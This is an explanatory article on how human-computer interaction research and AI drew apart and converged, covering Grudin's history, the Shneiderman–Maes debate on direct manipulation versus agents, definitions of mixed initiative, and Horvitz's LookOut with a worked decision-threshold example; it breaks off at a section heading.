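# Mixed-initiative interaction and interactive machine learning: how human-computer interaction research came back to AI

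## How the study of computer users parted from AI and met it again

Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers study how people use computers and design systems based on their findings. InformIT's *The Evolution of Human-Computer Interaction* defines usability, the field's central concern, as whether people want a piece of software, can work it, and get something done with it. Artificial intelligence (AI) began with a different goal, to build machines that rival human intelligence. For decades, researchers in the two fields mostly published in different places, even when they worked in the same department. Two lines of research have since brought the fields into closer contact. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the system may take the next step, depending on the situation. In interactive machine learning, a person gives input, sees the changed model at once, and corrects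 it in small, quick rounds. Both rest on assumptions about what users want and how they behave, which HCI researchers had methods for checking.

Direct manipulation is an interface style in which the user acts on visible objects with quick, reversible steps and sees the result at once, such as by dragging a file into a folder. An interface agent is software that monitors what a user does and acts on the user's behalf, for instance by opening the calendar when an email proposes a meeting. To pick out such emails, the software needs a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most classifiers learn from examples marked with the right answer, called the training label. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz describes a small classifier from 1999 that learned from about 1,000 emails, half labeled "relevant to scheduling" and half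 labeled "irrelevant". For each new message, it estimates the probability that the user will want the calendar. Other systems learn from a reward, a number that scores what the system just did, and adjust their behavior to get higher scores. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Today's chat assistants are language models with further training.

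### Why the fields stayed apart

Jonathan Grudin, who has a doctorate in cognitive psychology, worked on HCI in AI groups for years and was puzzled by the distance between the fields. Grudin (2009) tries to explain that distance in *AI and HCI*. He covers only the part of HCI centered on CHI, a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), because CHI researchers often share computer science departments with AI researchers and the lack of contact is most striking there. He calls the article a social history, and it focuses more on money, machines and careers than on theories.

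On his account, the fields had different goals, which led to many of their other differences. AI researchers set out to build a rival to human intelligence, while CHI researchers wanted to improve applications that were about to reach a mass market. Governments paid for AI and could wait a long time for results, though they cut funding sharply when their patience ran out. The companies involved in CHI sold products and wanted returns soon. AI researchers used expensive mainframes and later special workstations, but CHI researchers cared about machines that ordinary buyers could afford.

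AI researchers' grand promises made cooperation even harder. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Anyone who believed this had little reason to study command names or screen layouts, since intelligent machines would soon solve any remaining interface problems. AI researchers made similar promises in the 1980s, announcing that speech and ordinary language would soon become the main way to communicate with computers. At MCC, an American research consortium founded in response to Japan's AI program, managers turned down some HCI projects because the projects did not promise a tenfold gain in productivity.

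Grudin also finds a disagreement about intelligence itself. Many early AI researchers were mathematicians and logicians who worked on theorem proving and board games, where a few exact rules apply to a few well-defined objects. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, recalled that the founders had looked at human behavior only for clues about how to do tasks effectively. Grudin says that ambiguity suggests error to a logician, whereas HCI researchers took it as the normal condition. They held that nobody can design a complex interface from formal rules alone, and that designers have to try it out with people, early and often. This difference probably matters more than the funding for what came later, because a program that has to infer what its user wants is dealing with the kind of ambiguity that the early AI researchers had left out.

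AI projects sometimes studied their users, but these users differed from the ones CHI researchers studied. Governments were the main customers for speech and expert systems, and few of the people who worked with these systems had chosen them. Researchers trained these users first, then ran controlled experiments to find small but statistically significant effects. CHI researchers cared about discretionary use, by people who were free to stop using a system, and they tested small groups to find major problems. These differences made it hard for the two fields to use each other's findings.

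Grudin's best-known claim is that HCI and AI competed, so HCI grew during "AI winters", when funding and interest in AI collapsed. After early AI programs disappointed in 1960, managers at MIT's Lincoln Labs looked for new uses for two large computers and gave a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, access to them. He built Sketchpad, the first graphical user interface. After a damning British report on AI in 1973 and the end of the large American speech-understanding program in 1975, influential HCI laboratories formed at Xerox PARC, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere. Around 1990 the American defense research agency DARPA cut its AI funding after spending $2 billion (in 2009 dollars) without getting the autonomous land vehicle, pilot's associate or battlefield management system that researchers had promised. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from a peak of 4,000 to 5,000 in 1986–1988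 to below 2,000 in 1991. In the 1990s many computer science departments hired HCI faculty and added HCI to their core curricula.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only three downturns, and Grudin's own material contains exceptions. CHI held its first conference in 1983, at the start of an AI boom, and he dates the commercial breakthrough of the graphical interface to 1985, in the middle of it. MCC used money from the boom to hire many HCI researchers, including Grudin. During the AI winter of the 1990s, the National Science Foundation redirected much of its Human Interaction Program's budget to AI topics, so that winter did not simply free resources for HCI. The two fields did compete for money and students, but this competition looks like one cause among several, and perhaps a weaker one than the difference in goals.

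### What cheap computing changed

Grudin attributes the convergence mostly to hardware. Chips improved so quickly that storage, processing and network access became cheap, and by the 2000s machine learning could run on a standard PC or reach one through a browser. CHI researchers take up a technology when it is coming into widespread use. Graphical interfaces had existed in laboratories since the early 1960s, but CHI turned to them only after they had succeeded commercially. CHI likewise took up AI once recommender systems and similar products reached ordinary customers. AI researchers now had customers who could leave, so they had to care whether people could use what they built.

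This account explains the timing persuasively, but it is weaker as a measurement of convergence. Grudin points to workshops on "usable AI" in 2008 and 2009, a planned ACM journal on interactive intelligent systems, and a list of people who published in both fields, but he gives no count of papers or authors over time, and part of what he says about convergence is a forecast. Cheap hardware also explains only why the fields could meet, not what they would disagree about once they did. Two earlier arguments, one about the user and one about control, are more useful for understanding those disagreements.

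### From human factors to human actors

HCI has roots in the older field of human factors, also known as ergonomics, which fits machines to human capabilities. Grudin (2005) notes in *Three Faces of Human–Computer Interaction* that the people this field first studied could not choose their equipment, since employers hired assembly line workers to use a system and pilots flew the planes they were given. Liam Bannon, then at Aarhus University in Denmark, thought this origin had left HCI with too narrow a view of people. He made the argument in a 1989 conference paper and again in his chapter *From human factors to human actors* (1991), whose title became its slogan.

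In *Discovering the Human Actors in Human Factors*, Bannon (1989) traces one strand of the field back to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who broke manual work into exact movements so that managers could prescribe the most efficient ones. Taylor himself compared his ideal workman to an ox. Later researchers were kinder, but Bannon thought they still tended to treat the person as a component of the system, with a limited attention span and a faulty memory that the designer had to allow for. He wanted them to see people as actors who have values and motives, regulate their own behavior and coordinate it with others.

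Even the word "user" bothered Bannon, because it describes people only by their relation to the machine. An office worker also has colleagues, and a job in which the computer may play only a small part. Designers talk about "naive users", but these workers know their jobs well, and Bannon called the designers "work naive" for not understanding those jobs.

Bannon recommended that researchers study groups as well as individuals, since workers often have trouble coordinating through a system designed for one person at one screen. He also argued that researchers should leave the laboratory, because experiments remove the cues that people rely on in real work, and that they should involve users in design through prototypes, because people find it hard to judge a system they have never experienced. Bannon observed that when a system doesn't explain its behavior, people often make up an explanation.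 He was not writing about interface agents, but the point applies especially to them, because a program that acts without being asked gives its user more to explain.

Bannon (2011) later described the chapter as a short polemical essay, which seems fair because the 1989 paper offers little data of its own beyond a quotation from an office worker he interviewed in 1983. Its value lies in the standard it sets, which a system can fail by misidentifying what a person is trying to get done, or for whom, even when it correctly predicts their next click.

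### The debate of 1997

In 1997 Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes publicly debated how much a computer should do on its own. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, and Maes ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. They debated in January at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference and in March at CHI in Atlanta. Before the Atlanta debate, ACM (1997) announced that the direct-manipulation side would argue that most people want control and a feeling of having accomplished something. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) printed excerpts from the debates.

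In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman starts his case with three properties that make an interface easy to trust: the objects and actions of interest stay in view, the user points or presses labeled buttons instead of typing complex syntax, and every operation is fast, incremental and reversible, and the user sees its effect immediately. People who work this way can tell whether each step brings them closer to their goal, and change direction if it does not. They learn quickly, worry less and accept responsibility for the result because they caused it.

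An agent that acts on a guess upsets this even when it is usually right. After a surprising change, the user has to stop and find out what happened, then worries about when it will happen again, and may find no obvious way to undo it. Shneiderman argues that asking permission first does not remove the problem, because the question also interrupts the user. This is his best argument, since it shows that a mistake can keep causing trouble well after it happens. He cites pilots who switch off their automatic systems because they are unsure what the automation will do, perhaps just when it could have helped. He thinks the same happens in nuclear control rooms.

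He also showed what people can do with a good display. One of his examples plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. His group took some odd lines in the plot for a bug, but clicking on the points showed that they were all drug arrests from the same county on the same day. It is hard to see how anyone would have programmed an agent to look for that pattern.

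Maes replied that this kind of display needs orderly data and a trained user, and that computing was losing both. Twenty years earlier, a typical machine had one user, who had put every file where it was. By 1997, the screen showed a network that changed constantly and that nobody had organized. The typical user was becoming a consumer who could not program a video recorder, and users had more and more to keep track of. People with too much to do delegate, as a professor delegates to students, and she saw no other solution. Better interfaces would not remove the need to delegate, she argued, because people do not want to do some jobs at all. She said that she would not repair her own car engine even if it came with a perfect interface for doing so.

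She used "software agent" to mean a program that has information about an individual user's habits and interests, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as those interests change. Her group had built several, including Letizia and Kasbah. Letizia, by Henry Lieberman, tracked the pages a person read on the Web, looked ahead along the links from the current page, and pointed out those that seemed to match the person's interests. Kasbah bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and keep the price high until close to a two-month deadline.

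Maes and Shneiderman each made concessions. Maes insisted that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, that users must be able to bypass an agent, and that they should never feel out of control. She agreed that the most successful agents so far had no cartoon face and were nearly invisible. She also said she had chosen applications where an error, such as suggesting the wrong Web page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point. He allowed that adaptive algorithms might do useful work "below the table", much as a car's engine controls adjust to temperature while the driver just turns the key, as long as the part the user sees stays predictable.

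After those concessions, Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the debate's title suggests, but they still disagreed. Maes's agents, unlike a car's engine control, brought up things the user had not asked about. When an audience member pressed Shneiderman on how much autonomous behavior he would accept, he declined to answer in those terms and said that he favored automation that preserves the user's control and responsibility. Someone else asked whether the two positions would eventually merge into a "Shneider-Maes". Maes had already sketched such a system, a version of Shneiderman's own film-browsing display in which an agent highlights the regions that the viewer might like. Neither of them said how the agent should decide whether a highlight was worth distracting the user.

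Neither side had much evidence. Shneiderman called for studies of real users doing real tasks, and he was right that claims for adaptive interfaces had little support. But several of his examples of failure were talking bank tellers and Microsoft's cartoon-filled Bob program, which are evidence against chatty characters more than against predictive software. In the printed exchange, neither speaker cites a study comparing an agent with a direct-manipulation interface on the same task.

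Responsibility was just as hard to settle. At the CHI debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was using it to photograph the event, and nearly all the pictures were unusable because he did not know that the camera focuses on whatever is at the center of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague who used it, and perhaps the manufacturer for providing too little feedback. Maes held that people should answer for the agents they delegate to, and that software in general raises the same problem. The photographs suggest that both had a point, since someone can be named as responsible, but that helps very little if the device gave no sign of what it was about to do.

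Twelve years later, Lieberman (2009), who was not a neutral party, answered Shneiderman on predictability in *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*. He points out that ordinary software had already stopped being predictable. Few people, for example, can tell exactly where a picture will land when they insert it into a Microsoft Word document. He thinks reasonable behavior is the better test for complex programs, and that researchers can measure the trade-off between predictability and the convenience of having software guess what users want. He also names several projects in which the software's predictions confused users at first. The developers kept the predictions and added feedback and explanations, and usability improved a great deal. These cases weaken the claim that guessing and usability are incompatible, but they don't answer Shneiderman's point that surprises cause problems of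 their own.

Horvitz opened his 1999 paper with this dispute and took neither side. He wrote that designers should not build complex reasoning systems to patch a bad interface, and should not give up real gains in efficiency just to keep everything under manual control. Under his principles for combining the two approaches, the system decides whether to act based on how sure it is of the user's goal and how much harm a wrong guess would do. It makes this decision again for each new email, which replaces a general choice for or against agents.

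### Whether HCI "returned" to AI

The claim that HCI research came back to AI implies that the two fields were once together, that they separated, and that HCI moved back toward AI rather than the reverse. Grudin's history supports the separation well but the other two points only in part.

AI and HCI had early contact, and researchers in both count Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell as founders. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist whose government office funded much of early AI, doubted the grander forecasts for the field. He argued that a partnership between people and computers would be useful in the meantime, which he thought might last 10 years or 500. In 1977 a group that included Terry Winograd, then known for his AI work on language, and the psychologist Donald Norman published a study in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that identified usability problems in a natural-language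 system. Lieberman calls the two activities "intertwined" from the earliest days of computing. Grudin calls the contact sporadic and describes no period in which AI, which came out of mathematics and engineering, formed a single field with HCI, which came out of psychology.

The claim that HCI research came back to AI is weakest on direction, and Grudin's own word, "convergence", fits the history better than "return". Many of the people he names moved from AI toward HCI. In the 1980s James Hollan and Gerhard Fischer, who had published in AI venues, began to appear at CHI. Lieberman followed in the 1990s, and Horvitz and the speech researcher Sharon Oviatt, both primarily AI researchers, published there as well. Winograd left AI for HCI altogether, as *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* records. Those who moved from HCI toward AI included some recommender systems researchers, who started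 in HCI and spread to AI conferences, and later the growing number of HCI researchers who took up machine learning as a tool.

The convergence also involved individuals more than institutions. The Intelligent User Interfaces conference had sponsors from both fields, but when it resumed in 1997 it moved closer to AI and no closer to CHI. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on “Usable AI”*, Jameson, Spaulding and Yorke-Smith (2009) were still urging colleagues to treat interaction design and algorithm design as one problem, which suggests that most did not yet do so. Grudin thought the last obstacle might be finding a place to meet, since many prominent HCI researchers had by then moved to schools of information, away from their AI colleagues.

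## What it means for a person and a system to share initiative

One party has the initiative when it decides what comes next without waiting for a request, so that the other has to respond. It doesn't depend on who talks or works more. The voice-technology wiki OpenVoice points out that in an interview, the guest often speaks for longer, but the interviewer sets the agenda and asks the questions. Initiative is mixed when either party may take the initiative on the same matter, depending on the situation.

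Researchers have never agreed on one definition of mixed initiative. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) quotes Novick and Sutton's remark that people think they can recognize mixed initiative even if they can't define it. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) compares the best-known definitions. James Allen, of the University of Rochester, described a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best and, in the most general case, the parties negotiate their roles as they work. Horvitz described methods that interleave contributions from users and automated services so that they converge on a solution.

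Jiang and Arkin object that neither Allen nor Horvitz makes clear what initiative is. They add the condition that initiative is mixed only when each party has the authority to seize it from the other. This condition is worth keeping because a rigid division of labor can also let each side do what it does best, even though the two sides never share initiative.

### From a tutoring program to the interface

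The term "mixed initiative" comes from teaching and is 27 years older than the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. Jaime Carbonell used it in the title of his 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. Most teaching programs of the time worked through "frames", pieces of text with questions and expected answers that a teacher had typed in beforehand. Students could answer questions but couldn't ask them, because the program had nothing to look answers up in. Carbonell instead gave his program, SCHOLAR, a network of facts, concepts and procedures, which it used both to generate its own questions and to answer the student's.

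Sharing initiative takes more than letting both sides ask questions. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a chapter drawn partly from a report by William Clancey and Bruce Buchanan, contrasts mixed-initiative tutoring with MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had burns, the physician could ask why that mattered, and MYCIN would answer. The chapter classes MYCIN's dialogue as one-sided because the physician could not volunteer information or direct the program's reasoning. GUIDON, a tutor Clancey built on MYCIN's 450 medical rules, needed about 200 more rules for conducting the conversation, including rules for whether and how to interrupt.

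Linguists and dialogue researchers then studied how people pass control back and forth in conversation. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, applied a set of rules for the transfer of control to 1,862 turns of conversation. They found that people giving advice and people working on a task together divided control very differently and handed it over in different ways. Yang, Heeman and Hollingshead (2004), in *Towards understanding mixed-initiative in task-oriented dialogues*, argue that whoever opens a stretch of conversation controls it, and that the other speaker can show initiative only in restricted ways.

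The idea reached interface design in the late 1990s. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays that *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published in 1999, opens with the debate over agents and direct manipulation and places mixed initiative on the boundary between AI and HCI. In Horvitz's work of the same year, the next step could be an action as well as an utterance. His scheduling program could take the initiative by opening a calendar, and the user could take it back with the mouse. This makes misunderstandings more likely, since a click explains less than a sentence. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz called mutual understanding the core challenge, because people who work together need shared beliefs about the goal and about what each of them will contribute and when.

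### Steering the talk and steering the task

Someone can lead a conversation without leading the work that the conversation is about. In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), Chu-Carroll and Brown illustrated this with a student who wants to take a course on natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement, and asks an adviser who teaches it. If the adviser just names Dr. Smith, the student keeps the lead. If she replies that the student can't take the course without first taking AI, she turns the conversation to a problem the student hadn't raised, but leaves the student to solve it. If she adds that the student should take distributed programming instead and sit in on the language course, she is also leading the planning.

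Chu-Carroll and Brown call the lead in the conversation *dialogue initiative*. A speaker has it when she decides what the two speakers need to establish or agree on next. She has *task initiative* when she proposes what they should do, including how to go about the problem ("let's look at the first one first"). A speaker who takes the lead on the task normally takes the lead in the conversation too, since she is asking the other person to agree to her proposal. But speakers often lead the conversation without leading the task.

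They checked this on recorded dialogues about planning rail shipments, in which one person played a manager and another played the planning system. In 26.3% of the 1,042 turns, the person playing the system steered the conversation while the manager directed the task. The reverse happened in only four turns. Anyone tracking a single kind of initiative would therefore misdescribe about a quarter of the turns.

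The distinction is harder to apply than the adviser example suggests. Three people labeled a tenth of the dialogues, and Chu-Carroll and Brown measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative, and the convention they cite requires at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. They reasonably attribute the low task score to lopsided data, but the reliability of the task labels remains unproven. The manager held the task initiative in 96% of turns, and with data that uneven, kappa can be low even when labelers usually agree.

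They also built a model that predicts who will lead next. It keeps a score of the evidence for each speaker and updates it after every turn using eight types of cue. Asking "Any suggestions?" hands over both kinds of initiative, while asking a factual question, such as how far it is from Bath to Corning, usually doesn't change who leads. The model predicted who held the task initiative 99.1% of the time, but always naming the manager would have scored about 96%. Its 87.8% accuracy for dialogue initiative is more informative. In other kinds of dialogue, using the cues improved predictions by 2 to 4 percentage points for task initiative and 8 to 13 for dialogue initiative.

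### Allen's levels

In his 1999 essay, Allen graded mixed initiative by how much a party may do unprompted. At the lowest level, *unsolicited reporting*, a party volunteers information out of turn. Ramakrishnan and colleagues illustrate it with a telephone pizza service. When the system asks for a size and the caller says "sausage", the system notes the topping, asks for the size again and later skips its question about toppings. Even this modest freedom makes a large difference to the programmer, because a caller can supply the size, topping and crust in 24 ways, and the system keeps the lead throughout in only one of them.

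At the next level, *subdialogue initiation*, a party opens a short exchange to clear something up and then returns to the main business. In one of the rail dialogues, one speaker says the train would be back at 4, and the other asks whether that means morning or afternoon.

With *fixed subtask initiative*, each party leads on certain parts of the job, agreed beforehand. A traveler might choose the city and leave the flights to a travel agent. Saarland University's *Mixed initiative* describes a similar split in TRAINS, a rail-planning system that Allen worked on. The user keeps the initiative over the higher goals, and the system handles the details of reaching them. A strict reading of Jiang and Arkin's condition would exclude this level, because neither party can seize the other's part. TRAINS probably still meets the condition, since the system can point out that a goal may need to change.

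At the highest level, *negotiated initiative*, the parties discuss who should lead. In an example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a husband and wife each come home with news, and he asks whether she wants to go first. Few programs have anything like this exchange, which seems to require each party to know something about what the other can contribute.

### Neighboring ideas

Engineers often place machines on a scale of *levels of automation*, from full manual control to full autonomy. Mixed initiative has no fixed place on this scale, because it depends on who may change the division of work and not on how much the machine does. A machine that always does half the work would sit in the middle of the scale, yet it shares no initiative with its operator.

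*Adjustable autonomy* means that the machine's level of autonomy can change over time. Usage varies, but in one common version only the human supervisor decides how much the machine may do at a given moment, while in *adaptive autonomy* only the machine decides. Mixed initiative requires that both can. Jiang and Arkin found that many robots described as mixed-initiative don't meet this requirement, because the operator can take control from the robot but not the other way round. That is surely the safer design for many robots, but "adjustable autonomy" would be a more accurate name for it.

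An *adaptive interface* rearranges itself to suit its user, for instance by moving frequently used commands to the top of a menu. It uses a model of the user's habits, which a mixed-initiative system may also need. But moving a command changes the tools without proposing a step in the work, and often the user can do little in response except look for the command.

A person and a system can take turns without either choosing who leads. Novick and Sutton insisted that a contribution counts as initiative only if it is unanticipated, so alternating in a fixed order does not qualify. For example, a telephone menu takes turns with its caller, but the caller never gets to lead.

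### Four hard cases

Autocomplete on a phone keyboard suggests words after every keystroke. Although the writer doesn't request these suggestions, the software does not share initiative, because it makes them at the same point whatever the writer is doing. The two would share initiative over the wording if the program proposed a sentence only when there was good reason to, and the writer could accept it or keep typing. The writer would still decide the purpose of the message.

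A navigation app that reroutes without asking shares initiative with the driver. It changes the plan because it has detected something, such as a traffic jam, and the driver can overrule it by taking another road, after which the app has to replan. Jiang and Arkin divide a mission into setting the goal, planning and execution, and count the phases that both parties may lead. Here they share only planning, since the driver alone chooses the destination and steers. It also matters that the app announces the change, because a driver who doesn't know the route is different won't think to object, despite having the authority to do so.

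A chatbot that ends every reply with a question takes turns with the user but does not share initiative, though the questions make it look more like a partner. Each question puts pressure on the user to answer, which counts as initiative in one sense used in voice-interface design. But the user can ignore the question, and the chatbot will ask another next time whether or not there is anything to find out. If it asked only when a request was ambiguous, it would share initiative through what Allen calls a subdialogue.

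Autonomy and initiative are easiest to confuse when an agent works for an hour and then reports. The agent may make hundreds of decisions on its own, but if the person only sets the goal and the agent only plans and executes, no phase is open to both, so they don't share initiative. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, Dias Ferreira (2026) argues that most current agents act only when a request or some other outside event triggers them, and can't judge for themselves whether anything needs doing. He classes a coding agent that finishes a task for a developer as *delegated*, a term that also fits the agent described here. For the two to share initiative during the hour, the agent would need to be able to come back with a problem, and the person would need to be able to step in and redirect the work.

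### Initiative as something to regulate

In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) describe mixed initiative as "initiative regulation under uncertainty". A system can't fully observe what its user wants, so an unrequested contribution may derail the user, while too much deference may stall the work. In their account, the system must keep deciding who acts, when, and how strongly. The choice of how strongly to act is among suggesting, clarifying, executing and deferring.

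This leaves the definition mostly intact, because regulation concerns how well a system handles the initiative it has. A system that interrupts at the wrong moments still shares initiative with its user. Horvitz's 1999 principles already allowed for the uncertainty, but Kaur and colleagues add the idea of "how strongly" a system acts. A program that suggests a meeting time and one that sends the invitation have both taken the next step, but the invitation is much harder to take back. Kaur and colleagues use *commitment* to mean how consequential and irreversible an action is. They argue that designers should regulate commitment rather than autonomy, and allow less of it when the system's understanding is weak.

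Kaur and colleagues also criticize mixed-initiative systems for taking the task as given. Such a system decides how to proceed but rarely checks whether the user has framed the problem properly. An adviser program might find the student another seminar without checking whether the requirement applies to her. The criticism probably fits most existing systems, but the definition of mixed initiative doesn't impose this limit. Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, had already designed a system in which either the user or the system could set goals, and proposing to reconsider the task is one more step that either could take. It is uncertain whether users would welcome such proposals. Kaur and colleagues present no experiment on this, and they warn that an agent that raises gaps without restraint could overwhelm people with speculation.

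## How a system decides whether to act, ask or wait

A scheduling assistant can open a calendar when its user doesn't want one, or fail to open one when the user does. Any system that guesses at goals will make both mistakes, and unless its guesses improve, reducing one kind increases the other. Horvitz's 1999 paper gives a rule for balancing them, which compares actions by their *expected utility*, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The calculation can be done by hand, and researchers who build language-model agents still use versions of it.

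### Twelve principles for a system that guesses

Horvitz thought interface agents often guessed badly at what users wanted and acted at poor moments. He also thought their designers paid too little attention to the drawbacks of automation and gave users too few ways to call up a service or correct its results. His twelve principles respond to these faults.

Several of the principles concern whether to offer help. The service must give users real value beyond what they could easily get by hand. Because the user's goal is uncertain, the system should estimate how likely it is and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each action accordingly. Distracting the user is one drawback, so it may be better to delay a useful service until it will distract less. If the uncertainty matters, the system should ask, although needless questions also annoy users.

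Most of the remaining principles assume that the system will sometimes be wrong. Users need a quick way to start a service the system failed to offer and to dismiss one they did not ask for. Designers should limit the disruption from wrong guesses, for instance by letting an ignored offer time out. A system that is unsure of the details should do less and get it right, and users should be able to finish or correct its work easily. Horvitz also wants the system to be as polite as people expect a helpful assistant to be. It should remember recent exchanges so that the user can refer back to them, and keep learning about the user's needs by observation.

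Only the principles about weighing harms and asking questions are expressed mathematically, but the advice on limiting damage matters just as much because it changes the numbers used in the calculation.

### LookOut, from the email to the calendar

Horvitz tried out the principles in LookOut, his scheduling program for Microsoft Outlook. Outlook users who wanted to act on an emailed invitation had to open the calendar, find the right day, enter the time and type a subject. LookOut could do all of this by itself or after a single click.

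Suppose a colleague writes to suggest a meeting tomorrow afternoon. When the user opens the message, LookOut's classifier, trained on 1,000 labeled emails, estimates the probability that the user will want to see the calendar or make an appointment. If the probability is low, LookOut waits. If it is in a middle range, LookOut asks whether the user would like to schedule something. If it is high, LookOut works out the date and time, opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment for the user to edit and save.

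LookOut works out dates from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email means today. It also has rules for looser expressions such as "grab lunch" and "within a couple of weeks". When it can't determine which day the sender meant, it shows the whole week and lets the user choose. A week view is less helpful than a correct appointment, but much better than an appointment on the wrong day.

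In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asks questions aloud and listens for the reply. The user can say "sure" or "go away", or close the message. If no answer comes, the character makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. How long it stays depends on how likely the user is to want help, and it stays longer if it hears a "hmmm". Horvitz wanted it to behave like a "courteous butler". Users who want no interruptions can switch LookOut to manual, so that it acts only when they click its icon. They can also have it put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in.

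LookOut keeps learning from its user. If the user opens the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saves that message as an example of a relevant one. It can retrain itself on a schedule the user sets. It also learns how long to wait before offering help from how long the user spends reading.

### The action threshold

Horvitz starts with only two options, acting and waiting. In his model the user either wants the service or does not, although people's goals are often less definite. Each of the four resulting outcomes has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Horvitz does not publish the utilities that LookOut used, so the ones below are invented for illustration. The last row is needed once asking becomes an option.

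| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Waiting is worth 0.3 even when the user wants to schedule, because the user can still open the calendar by hand.

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants to schedule. The expected utilities are then:

Acting: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Waiting: *p* × 0.3 + (1 − *p*) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 0.5*p*

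Compared with waiting, acting gains something if the user wants the service and loses something if not. Call the gain *B*, which here is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the loss *L*, which is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The gain arrives with probability *p* and the loss with probability 1 − *p*, so acting is better whenever

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

and the two options are equally good at

*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *B*).

This is the action threshold. With the numbers in the table, it is 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.53. If LookOut estimates a 60% chance that the user wants to schedule, acting is worth 0.6 and waiting 0.5, so it should act. At 40%, acting is worth 0.4 and waiting 0.6, so it should wait.

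The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a well-timed calendar. Any threshold a person chooses also implies a ratio. Someone who tells LookOut to act only above 0.9 is treating the loss from an unwanted calendar as nine times the gain from a wanted one, even if they don't think of it that way. Horvitz therefore let people set thresholds directly.

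The threshold should change with the situation. On a larger screen, an unwanted calendar covers less of what the user is reading. If that raises the value of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.4, *L* falls to 0.4 and the threshold drops to 0.36. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar does more harm, so the threshold rises. Horvitz also suggests that a hurried user loses more when help doesn't come. If the value of waiting when help is wanted falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.53 to 0.47. But a hurried user may also be more annoyed by an unwanted window, which would raise the threshold. The net effect depends on the size of both changes.

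### Asking as a third option

Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted action straight away. It therefore suits intermediate probabilities, where the system is least sure. With the values in the table, the expected utility of asking is 0.6 + 0.2*p*, and the system should choose whichever of the three options has the highest expected utility at the current probability.

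| Probability that the user wants to schedule | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.20 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.90 | Act |

There are now two thresholds, each with the same form as the original. Compared with waiting, asking loses 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 if the user doesn't want the service and gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 if the user does, so the system should start asking when the probability that the user wants the service reaches 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. Compared with acting, asking gains 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 if the user doesn't want the service and loses 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the user does, so the system should stop asking and act at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The old threshold of 0.53 lies between the two and no longer has any effect. Between 0.29 and 0.75, the system now asks instead of taking the risk of waiting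 or acting.

If a question is bad enough, asking it is never the best choice, however uncertain the system is. Suppose asking is worth only 0.6 if the user wants to schedule and 0.4 if not, perhaps because the animated character takes too long. Asking then becomes better than waiting when *p* reaches 0.57, but acting is already the best choice from 0.53. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, prove a general version for any number of options. If the value of each option is a straight line in *p*, an option is the best choice only where its line is the highest. A designer who finds that a question is never the best choice has to improve or remove it, since asking it less often will not help.

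The calculation also shows why Horvitz put so much effort into making mistakes easy to undo, since the system then has less need to ask questions. If users can dismiss an unwanted calendar with one click, raising its value from 0 to 0.4, the system should ask only when the probability is between 0.29 and 0.50, and act above that.

### Whether the probability is right

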